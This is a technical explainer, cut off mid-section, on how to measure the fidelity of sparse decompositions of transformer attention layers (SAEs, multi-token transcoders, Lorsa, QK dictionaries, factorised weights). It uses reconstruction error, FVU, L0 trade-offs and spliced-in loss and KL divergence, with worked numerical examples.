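# Fidelity metrics for sparse decompositions of attention layers

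## What an attention layer computes and what its sparse decompositions model

A transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Only the attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer determines which earlier tokens to read from and copies information from them.

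Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, break attention layers into many simple parts, only a few of which are active at any one token. This is called a sparse decomposition, and a fidelity metric measures how closely the parts match the original layer. It is easiest to measure whether the parts add up to the layer's output. But a decomposition may reproduce the information the layer copied from certain tokens and still give a wrong account, or none, of why the layer read from those tokens. Whether a metric could detect this depends on what the decomposition contains.

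### One attention head, step by step

A token's residual stream is the vector that the model updates from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream of token $i$ as it enters an attention layer, and $d$ for its dimension.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard formulas, and for a single head they come to the following. The head first multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices:

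$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the token that is reading, $i$. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ belong to a token $j$ that it might read from. All of them have length $d_{\text{head}}$, which is much smaller than $d$: in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the figures are 64 and 768. The head then computes an attention score for each pair of tokens,

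$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

which is high when the query and the key are long and point the same way. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers token $i$ and everything before it, because a language model cannot read ahead. For each reading token the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Together they make up the head's attention pattern. Last, the head averages the values with these weights and maps the average back to the size of the residual stream with an output matrix $W_O$:

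$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O z_i$$

The output of the whole layer at token $i$ is the sum of $o_i$ over its heads.

Suppose the tokens so far are "Aunt", "Sally" and "Aunt", and the last token's attention scores for them are 0, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the values were single numbers, say 1, 10 and 1, the weighted average would be about 8.1. Scores of 5, 7 and 5 would give the same weights, since the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

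Substituting these definitions into one another shows that the four matrices act only in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The left-hand pair is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The right-hand pair is the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended token and how it writes that information. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) credits this division to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 for attention-only transformers. Both products are $d \times d$ matrices, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so a head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream.

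Most real models normalise the residual stream before the head reads it, a step that the neighbouring matrices can largely absorb. Many also encode position by rotating queries and keys. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes the resulting QK matrix as $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $\tau$ is the distance between the two tokens and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on it. The same two words can therefore get a high score when they are adjacent and a low one when they are fifty tokens apart.

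### What the layer moved, and why it attended there

If the attention pattern is held fixed, $o_i$ is a linear function of the source vectors $x_j$. Anthropic's first attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how internal features influence one another as the model produces an answer, used this simplification. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes what those graphs left out. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the features on the earlier "Sally" token to the answer. The edge correctly shows that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to that token, but it does not explain why the model attended to that token rather than another.

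The gap is clearer in a multiple-choice question. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options A) 1776, B) 1945 and C) 1865, the model answers "B", and the graph has an edge from the token "B" to the answer. The model uses all the relevant knowledge in choosing B over A and C, and a graph with fixed attention patterns doesn't represent how the model makes that choice.

So a decomposition may explain what the layer moved, or why it attended where it did. Even a perfectly accurate attention pattern shows only where the head attended, though it is easy to mistake for an explanation of why. The reasons are in the scores and in whatever features of the two tokens raised or lowered them. Routing refers to both which source tokens a layer reads from at each position and which features cause it to do so.

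*Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives some evidence against studying the copied content alone and leaving routing for later. They compared features that a model learned jointly with how they move between tokens against features learned without regard to movement and then sent through the heads. In one version of the test, the features learned without regard to movement were much harder to interpret, often attending very broadly or mixing unrelated meanings. They also reconstructed the layer comparably or worse, except when very few features were active. In another version the difference was slight. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that what a layer moves and where it moves it are probably coupled, and they name pattern formation as the main remaining problem.

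### Dictionaries, and why heads will not do as units

Most decompositions take their form from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_m f_m(x)\, d_m, \qquad f_m(x) \ge 0$$

Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_m(x)$ is how active the feature is on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Ideally each feature has a single meaning. Training favors accurate sums that use few features, so nearly all the $f_m(x)$ are zero on any given input. L0 is the average number of nonzero activations per token. If five features have activations (0, 3, 0, 0, 1) at one token and (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) at the next, L0 over the two tokens is 1.5. A lower L0 makes the explanation shorter but usually makes the sum less accurate, so L0 means little without a measure of the error.

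Some attention heads have well-known roles. Induction heads, for example, continue a repeated phrase: after "Harry Potter" has occurred once, they attend from the next "Harry" to the earlier "Potter" and copy it. Most heads have no such clear role, so they may not be good enough parts for analysing a layer, even though they are few and built into the model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term attention superposition for the hypothesis that one head contains several units of behaviour and that one unit is spread over several heads.

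The first half is well supported. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected by hand the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. This estimate rests on human judgement, but individual heads can be examined directly. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied as a counter of line width. It attends from one newline to a previous newline, but also from the second half of a split word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1. Its queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours.

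A head's behaviours are sometimes hard to count. The same team studied a head they already knew picked the answer in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it attended more broadly to whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. They could not tell whether this is one general behaviour or many that share a template, though their best guess is one.

The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is more indirect. Jermyn et al. trained two decompositions, one whose units could draw on any mixture of heads and one whose units each had to use a single head. At equal error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active units, and its units attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In the decomposition trained by He et al., about a quarter of the learned units were spread over multiple heads. Bushnaq et al. came closest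 to a causal test. They removed a single component of the query weights in a small four-layer model, and attention to the most recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads of that layer that had attended strongly to those tokens.

Yet Luger and colleagues reported in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of a feature spread across heads in a real language model. Their stricter standard requires a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Attention to the previous token would probably not qualify, since one head in the four-layer model puts about 60% of its attention there and is easy to recognise by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues also apply a strict standard, using the word "superposition" only for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across.

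Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several unrelated behaviours without any superposition, because its output has many dimensions and it can write each behaviour in a different direction, unlike a single neuron, whose output is one direction. With or without superposition, the head is the wrong unit of analysis, and the layer may be too. Jermyn and colleagues found that one SAE trained on two layers' value vectors together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs at the same error.

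### Five kinds of decomposition

The simplest approach is to train an SAE on what the heads produce. Kissane and colleagues take the vectors $z_i$ of all heads in a layer, before the output matrix, and join them end to end. Joining them allows a feature to draw on several heads, and each head's slice of the feature direction still indicates how much that head contributes. One can also split a feature's activation by source token. If $w_m^h$ is the slice of the SAE's input weights that reads from head $h$, then token $j$ contributes

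$$c_{ij} = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\; w_m^h \cdot v^h_j$$

to feature $m$ at token $i$, leaving aside the offset and the cut-off at zero. This is the feature's source contribution. The weights $a^h_{ij}$ in it come from the original model. The SAE itself starts from vectors in which the softmax has already done its work, and it contains no queries, keys or scores. Jermyn and colleagues accordingly found these features no help with how patterns form.

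Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues developed, start from the layer's input. An encoder computes feature activations $f_m(x_j)$ at each source token, an attention step carries them to later tokens, and a decoder writes them out:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{mh}\, a^h_{ij} \Big) f_m(x_j)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted output, and $\lambda_{mh}$ are the feature's head loadings. The loadings mix the original heads' patterns into a pattern for that feature, and they may be negative. With 100,000 features per transcoder on an 18-layer model, many features had clean attention patterns, including one that attends to whatever breaks a repeating sequence. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads. Unlike an SAE on the output, this kind of transcoder gives each feature a source side and a destination side. It shows which heads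 carry a feature, but it doesn't explain why those heads attended as they did, because it copies every $a^h_{ij}$ from the model.

A replacement layer computes its own patterns. In Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the design of He and colleagues, the units are themselves small attention heads, thousands of them, each with its own one-dimensional value and output:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{m \in \text{top } K} w^O_m\, z^m_i, \qquad z^m_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{a}^m_{ij}\; (w^V_m \cdot x_j)$$

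Only the $K$ units with the largest $z^m_i$ are active at a given token. The replacement layer computes the weights $\tilde{a}^m_{ij}$ from its own learned queries and keys. For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, He et al. use about 6,000 units with 64 active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, they use about 32,000 units with 128 active per token.

The queries and keys are the less sparse part of the design. He and colleagues found that making them low-dimensional reduced performance, so they kept the queries and keys at full size and had groups of units share them. This leaves 96 separate QK circuits in a Pythia layer and 256 in a Llama layer. One could describe the result as a layer with eight times the usual number of heads and a sparse output side, and He and colleagues say that a sharing group is almost identical to an ordinary head apart from the sparsity.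 Training minimises only the error in the output, with no term for matching the original attention patterns, and the learned QK circuits are not mere copies of the original ones.

Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar approach, training a wide attention layer with penalties that favour simple QK and OV circuits. They got some interpretable heads but could not solve their training problems, partly, they say, because they had no clear quantitative metric for comparing variants. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with sparse replacements for the layers that process each token separately, and the site can now generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

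Other researchers decompose the QK circuit directly and leave the copying aside. In the version that Jermyn and colleagues call QK diagonalization, one encoder turns a head's queries into features $f_m$ and another turns its keys into features $g_m$. Only features with the same index interact:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m f_m(q_i)\, g_m(k_j)$$

A softmax over these scores gives a reconstructed pattern, and the training loss penalises both its difference from the original pattern and the number of active features. The simplest form of the method had trouble matching the patterns with few features. Kamath and colleagues take features from SAEs on the residual stream and expand the model's own scores into contributions from pairs of these features, without training on the pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks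 instead for low-rank subspaces in which queries and keys line up when a head assigns a high score, and gives these subspaces human-readable interpretations.

The last kind takes apart the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where each term, a subcomponent, reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. They choose the terms by ablation, so that on any input the model can do without most of them. Since the query and key matrices of all heads in a layer are stacked together, a subcomponent can span heads, and most of them do. The second layer of their four-layer model ended up with 15 active subcomponents in the query matrix and 48 in the key matrix, so its whole QK circuit comes down to at most 720 pairs. In one of these pairs the query side responds to verbs like "is"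 and "seems" and the key side to the word "it". Together they make the layer attend from "is" back to "it", including, rather often, an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

Singular value decomposition is the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. It needs no training, but the number of terms cannot exceed the matrix's rank. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that attention in a toy model splits into a few terms only when at least one feature pair of interest is present, and that the splits in Pythia generally become sparser over training.

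### What there is to check

Luger and colleagues observe that SAEs on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all model the OV side the same way, by learning a large dictionary of single output directions. They consider this a weakness for behaviours such as copying, which move many kinds of content and so are split over many units. The three methods differ in how they handle the attention pattern, and this determines which fidelity questions make sense for each.

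A decomposition that contains no attention pattern has no routing to evaluate. One that inherits the pattern matches each head's original pattern by construction, so a perfect agreement score is not evidence of fidelity, though one can still test whether the features use the right heads. Only a computed pattern can disagree with the original, and even then the comparison takes some care. Lorsa's units do not correspond one to one to the model's heads, so there is no obvious original pattern to compare each unit with. With factorised weights, the pattern matches almost automatically while every subcomponent is active, so the real test is whether it still matches when only the few supposedly important subcomponents remain.

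| Kind of decomposition | Fitted to match | Attention pattern | Questions one can put to it | Questions it leaves no room for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs (Kissane and colleagues) | Head outputs, after the softmax | Absent | Is the output right? Do the features have clear meanings? | Where and why the layer attended; source contributions use the model's own pattern |
| Multi-token transcoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | Layer output | Inherited | Is the output right? Does each feature travel through the right heads, from the right tokens? | Why those heads attended there |
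| Replacement layer with its own queries and keys (Lorsa, He and colleagues) | Layer output | Computed | Is the output right? Do the units read from the right tokens, and for the right reasons? | None in principle, but no head-by-head comparison of patterns |
| Dictionary trained on the QK circuit (QK diagonalization, Jermyn and colleagues) | Attention pattern | Computed | Is the pattern right? Are the query-key feature pairs the ones the model uses? | What the layer moved |
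| Factorised weights (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Final output of the model under ablation | Computed, from parts of the original weights | Do the few important parts suffice for the output and the pattern? Are the query-key pairs the right ones? | None in principle |

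## Error in the reconstructed output

Every decomposition described above, except dictionaries trained only on the QK circuit, produces a vector that should equal one the layer computed. The error is the difference between the two vectors. Since SAEs and Lorsa are trained to make this error small, a low error on new text shows, first of all, that the training worked.

### Mean squared error, normalised error and FVU

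Let $y_t$ be the original vector at token $t$ and $\hat y_t$ its reconstruction. Over $T$ tokens the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is expressed in squared activation units, which makes it poor for comparing layers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that MSE varies substantially across layers and model sizes, since later layers tend to have larger activations. In *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that the raw lengths of activation vectors can differ by several orders of magnitude between places in the model.

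A normalised error divides by some measure of the original's size. The usual choice is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar y \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of $y_t$ over the dataset. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a decomposition that always answered with the average would score 1. Explained variance is simply 1 minus FVU. The definitions in use differ slightly. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) writes the numerator as the variance of the error, and taken literally this gives a perfect score to a reconstruction that is off by the same vector at every token.

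Other authors divide the average length of the error by the average length of the original. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports both this ratio and explained variance for the chess model Leela Chess Zero, using Lorsa for the attention layers and other sparse replacements for the remaining layers. The length ratio is below 0.3 in every layer, and explained variance is above 0.6, which means an FVU below 0.4. FVU uses squared lengths, and 0.3 squared is only 0.09, so an FVU near 0.4 would mean either that the outputs have a large constant part, which lengthens the vectors without adding variance, or that a few squares of the board have far larger errors than the rest.

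### Before or after the output matrix

Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the head outputs, before the output matrix $W_O$, so that they could split each feature by head. They expected SAEs trained after $W_O$ to find the same features, because $W_O$ is a linear map. That may well be true, but the reconstruction error differs between the two places, because an error $e$ in the head outputs becomes $W_O e$ in the layer's output, and $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others.

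For example, a layer might have two heads that each output a single number, with the pair taking the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) over four tokens. The mean is zero, and the mean squared distance from it is 2. A decomposition that reproduces the first number exactly and always outputs 0 for the second has an MSE of 1 and an FVU of 0.5. If $W_O$ then multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the mean squared distance rises to 10, the MSE stays at 1, and the FVU falls to 0.1. A decomposition that instead reproduces the second number exactly and outputs 0 for the first also has an FVU of 0.5 before $W_O$, but 0.9 after it.

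In the same example, the error after $W_O$ has length 1 and the output has length $\sqrt{10}$, a ratio of 0.32. If the layer also writes a constant 5 in a third direction, and the decomposition's offset reproduces it exactly, the ratio falls to 0.17, but MSE and FVU do not change.

In real models, $W_O$ shrinks some directions much more than others. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of activations, which is roughly the number of directions across which their variation is spread. It was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, against about 90% for the residual stream and MLP layers. The paper attributes much of the difference to $W_O$, which compresses the head outputs into fewer directions. The reconstruction error of an SAE on the head outputs therefore includes, at full size, errors that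 $W_O$ would have shrunk.

Some published errors are measured before the output projection $W_O$ and others after it. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs reconstruct the head outputs, while those in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, reconstruct the layer's output. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) combines the two approaches in a model that matches images with text. Each head has its own encoder, which reads that head's output, but the training target is the sum after $W_O$. If one of these designs has an FVU of 0.2 and another has 0.3, those values can't be used to judge which is more faithful.

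### Error against L0

Allowing more active features usually lowers the error, so researchers train several versions at different sparsity levels and plot error against L0. The better method has lower error at the same L0. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* describes a way to get the whole curve from one SAE. That SAE matched or beat SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active features.

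Wang and colleagues' results for one attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B are a typical pair of curves, one for each of two dictionaries. Both dictionaries have 32,768 features and reconstruct the layer's output. The second started training with its features in the subspace that the outputs occupy.

| L0 | Normalised error, standard start | Normalised error, start in the occupied directions |
|---|---|---|
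| 40 | 0.363 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 0.334 | 0.317 |
| 60 | 0.311 | 0.300 |
| 70 | 0.293 | 0.286 |
| 80 | 0.278 | 0.273 |

At an L0 of 40, the second dictionary's error is 0.026 lower than the standard dictionary's, and at 80 it is less than 0.005 lower. The second dictionary matches the standard dictionary's error of 0.334 with about 42 active features instead of 50, and its error of 0.278 with about 76 instead of 80. Whether one method is "twice as sparse at equal error" therefore depends on the error level used for the comparison. Curves can also cross, as they did in Jermyn and colleagues' test of features learned without regard to movement.

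The table also shows that error is a poor measure of how many of a dictionary's features are ever active. At an L0 of 40, about 20,400 of the standard dictionary's features (62%) never became active over ten million tokens, compared with about 11 in the second dictionary. Despite that difference, the error was 0.363 for the standard dictionary and 0.337 for the second.

### Rebuilding a vector and predicting it

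An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a replacement layer starts from the residual stream before attention and has to compute where to attend, what to copy and how to write it. He et al. compared an SAE with Lorsa, a replacement layer, on the fourth layer of Pythia-160M, varying the number of parameters and active units. Lorsa had the higher error, which they call reasonable because an SAE's input and output are identical. Lorsa's FVU was also generally higher across the layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B.

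Matching the SAE and Lorsa by parameter count gives the SAE a further advantage, because it then has about twice as many units. An SAE feature has one vector for reading and one for writing. A Lorsa unit has both of these plus its share of the query and key parameters, which doubles its parameter count.

Lorsa's higher error therefore doesn't show that it represents the layer less faithfully. Part of the error arises because Lorsa computes its own routing, whereas the SAE relies on the original model's. A multi-token transcoder's error should fall between the two, because it starts from the layer's input but copies the attention patterns. If researchers chose among decompositions by error alone, they would tend to pick the ones that explain least about why the layer attends where it does. Error is a fair way to compare two designs if they have the same input and target and reuse the same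 parts of the original model's computation.

### Two arguments from error in Anthropic's update

In their April 2025 update, Jermyn and colleagues used error to compare variants of one design. In one comparison, the test of attention superposition mentioned earlier, multi-token transcoders limited to a single head per feature needed two to four times the L0 of ordinary ones to reach the same error.

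A single-head transcoder is an ordinary transcoder whose other loadings are zero, so with perfect training it could never do better than an ordinary one. Some gap was therefore expected, and the evidence for attention superposition is the size of that gap. Several things could contribute to it. Two induction heads with slightly different patterns could make a mixed unit do better than two separate ones, even if each head made sense by itself. Ordinary transcoders can also subtract one head's pattern from another's. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attend to the present token and negatively to the one before it, and were unsure what these are for. Some of the ordinary transcoders' advantage may come from this extra freedom and not from anything the model does. Jermyn and colleagues called the result, together with the fact that single-head features looked worse, a "moderate update"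 towards attention superposition, which seems about right.

The other comparison was between one joint SAE on the value vectors of two layers and a separate SAE for each layer. The layers were the 4th and 10th of an 18-layer model, picked for their clear induction heads. The separate SAEs together needed about twice the joint SAE's L0 to reach the same error, and the joint SAE's normalised error was roughly 0.3 lower at equal L0.

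Jermyn and colleagues plotted the two separate SAEs as a single point by adding their L0s and dividing the sum of their errors by $\sqrt 2$. If these errors are ordinary fractions of variance, it would be more natural to average them. For two layers with equal errors, the average is about 30% lower than the figure they used. Part of the joint SAE's advantage could then come from how they combined the errors, unless they normalised the joint SAE's error in a matching way.

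There is also a simpler explanation than attention features that span layers. Value vectors are a linear function of the residual stream, and much of the stream's content at layer 4 is still there at layer 10, so a feature such as "this token is a surname" may appear in both sets of value vectors. Two separate SAEs count it twice and a joint one counts it once, which alone could halve the L0. The comparison is good evidence that the two layers have overlapping information available to copy. But every token has a value vector, whether or not any head attends to it, so the result gives no evidence about whether the layers move that information between the same tokens or for the same reasons.

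### What Lorsa's error says about its queries and keys

Output error can sometimes reveal that a decomposition's routing is too simple. On Pythia-160M, with contexts of 256 and 1,024 tokens, Lorsa's error rose sharply when the dimension of its queries and keys fell below the original heads' 64, so He et al. kept them at full size.

He and colleagues held the number of parameters per unit constant, so a lower dimension allowed more independent sets of queries and keys. At dimension 16 there would be four times as many sets as at 64, each serving a quarter as many units. Crowding of units within a set is therefore an unlikely cause of the damage. They suggest that the QK circuits of attention units may really be multidimensional. An induction unit, for instance, has to match whatever the previous token was, and this may take many directions. Difficulty training small QK circuits could produce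 the same curve, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

They also varied how many independent sets of queries and keys the units share. The error stayed about the same under moderate sharing but rose sharply once there were fewer sets than the original layer has heads (12 in this model). Below that number, Lorsa cannot form enough different attention patterns to reproduce the output. Above it, quite different ways of dividing the layer's routing into parts give similar errors. Even a Lorsa with queries and keys fixed at the original model's did only slightly worse. Low error therefore rules out routing that is too poor to produce the outputs, but many different routings remain possible.

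### Errors that two methods share

Lorsa and SAEs tend to have large errors on the same layers and tokens. He et al. trained both on the same attention layers and found that their FVUs rise and fall together from layer to layer. In three layers of Pythia-160M, they found that the sizes of the two errors are correlated across tokens, and that over about 10,000 tokens the errors also tend to point in similar directions.

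Some researchers call this common remainder "dark matter", a name others use for the part of an activation that SAEs fail to capture. It may consist of very rare features, features that are active nearly everywhere, or structure that is not a sum of directions. The decomposition may also introduce some of it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error into a linear and a nonlinear part, and reports modest evidence that the nonlinear part contains more error introduced by the SAE than the linear part does.

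The correlation is mildly reassuring about routing. An SAE on attention outputs starts after the softmax and cannot attend to the wrong token, so any error Lorsa shares with it probably comes from the sparse output side. Mistakes in attention are more likely to be in the error they don't share. Subtracting one FVU from the other does not measure that unshared error, because the two dictionaries are different and errors can cancel. The correlation also makes an SAE a poor independent check on Lorsa's output, since a behaviour that one misses is more likely to be missing from the other.

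### What an average hides

FVU adds up squared errors over all tokens, so tokens with large activations dominate it. Suppose 99 tokens have outputs at a squared distance of 1 from the average and one token is at 901. A decomposition that reconstructs that one token exactly and outputs the average for the other 99 has an FVU of 99/1,000, or about 0.1. When Wang and colleagues measured effective rank, very rare outliers similarly inflated the variance in certain directions, so they excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Lieberum and colleagues exclude padding and the markers for the start and end of a text when they average. These exclusions are sensible, but FVUs computed with different exclusions are not comparable.

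By contrast, errors in rare behaviour barely affect the FVU. For example, suppose a head picks the answer to multiple-choice questions, which supply one token in 100,000. If the head's outputs on those tokens are of ordinary size, a decomposition that gets every one of them completely wrong adds only about 0.00001 to the FVU. Yet these may be the tokens on which someone wanted to explain the head's behaviour. Computing the error separately on the prompts of interest is an easy fix.

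An average over tokens also weights errors in all directions equally, although the rest of the model is more sensitive to some directions than others. Lieberum and colleagues point out that FVU doesn't measure how an error affects later computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that researchers came to prefer transcoders over SAEs for MLP layers partly because, at similar FVU, transcoders change the model's predictions less. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes the same mismatch in SAEs trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which generally have large reconstruction errors but change those predictions little. The paper also reports that lengthening an error vector typically had little effect on the predictions at first, and that the effect grew steadily only beyond a certain length, so an error's effect need not be proportional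 to its size.

Reconstruction error matters even in directions that don't affect the prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE with a normalised error of 0.24 at 64 active features, compared with 0.13 for a standard SAE. With the new SAE in place, the model predicts the next token better than it does unmodified. *ScopeSAE* attributes this to the SAE discarding directions irrelevant to prediction, and argues that the higher error therefore doesn't indicate a worse reconstruction. Discarding those directions may help in finding useful features, but a reconstruction that predicts better than the model no longer describes the model. This departure raises the normalised error, while the prediction loss improves.

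Directions that account for little of the variance in an attention layer's output can still matter, because later layers compute their queries and keys from what earlier layers wrote. For example, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" because a head in a previous layer has marked that token as coming after "Harry". If this mark accounts for 1% of the variance in the earlier layer's output, a decomposition that loses it has an FVU only 0.01 higher, but the induction head no longer attends to the right token.

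## Model loss with the decomposition spliced in

An error too small to show in the FVU may still affect later layers. Researchers test for this by running the whole model with the reconstruction in place of the layer's real output, which they call splicing in. Every later layer then computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that contains the reconstruction, and the researchers measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

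### Loss increase and KL divergence

At each position a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ln p_t(w_t), \qquad \Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}$$

Here $w_t$ is the token that follows position $t$, and $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$. A loss increase $\Delta\text{CE}$ of 0.04 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token fell by about 4%. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used this increase as their primary metric and FVU as a secondary one.

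The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole distributions, $p_t$ from the original and $\hat p_t$ from the spliced model:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\, \ln\frac{p_t(v)}{\hat p_t(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions everywhere.

Equal loss is a much weaker condition than equal output distributions. Suppose the vocabulary has two words and the text has two positions. The original model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, while the spliced model gives it 0.2 and then 0.8. Both have a loss of 0.92, so the loss increase is zero, but the models disagree at both positions about which word is more likely, and the KL divergence is 0.83. Predictions can also change at a single position without changing the loss. If the right word keeps its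 probability of 0.5 while two wrong words swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the loss stays the same and the KL divergence at that position is 0.42.

Loss increase and KL divergence would agree, on average, on text sampled from the original model. Real text has a different distribution, and on it a spliced model can even have a lower loss than the original, as the SAE in *ScopeSAE* did. The loss increase is then negative, which KL divergence can never be. KL divergence is therefore better for judging whether a decomposition matches the model.

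Methods with similar FVU can also rank differently on KL. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested transcoders against sparsified MLPs, which keep only a few of a layer's own neurons active and add a trained correction. The transcoders' FVU fell between those of two sparsified versions, but their KL was substantially higher than that of any neuron-based version. Part of this gap may exist because the corrections were trained partly to lower KL.

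### Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

An increase of 0.04 may be small for a layer the model depends on heavily and large for one it hardly needs. Loss recovered puts the increase on a scale set by removing, or ablating, the layer:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as badly as the ablation scores 0%.

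The loss recovered depends on how the layer is removed. Suppose the original loss is 3.00 and the spliced loss is 3.04. Zero ablation, which replaces the layer's output with a vector of zeros, raises the loss to 3.20. The decomposition raises the loss by 0.04, a fifth of the 0.20 increase from zero ablation, so loss recovered is 80%. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset, raises the loss only to 3.10. Against this baseline, the same decomposition recovers 60%.

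Mean ablation usually does less damage because it preserves the constant part of the output, which later layers rely on. It is also the fairer baseline. In the example, a decomposition that always output the mean would recover half the loss measured against zero ablation, even though its output would be the same for every input and its FVU would be 1.

Zero ablation is nevertheless common. Kissane and colleagues used it for their attention SAEs in 2024, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for residual-stream SAEs as the main check on the model's behaviour. Zeroing the residual stream is an extreme baseline because it deletes everything the model has computed about a token up to that layer. If this raised the loss by 8, a reconstruction that raised it by 0.04 would recover 99.5% of the increase.

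### Why the score is fragile for one attention layer

A single attention layer has the opposite problem, since removing it often raises the loss very little. Lieberum and colleagues point out that one layer's output is typically a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output only slightly changes what later layers receive. They found that FVU was roughly comparable for SAEs on attention layers, MLP layers and the residual stream, but splicing in the residual stream SAEs consistently increased the loss more.

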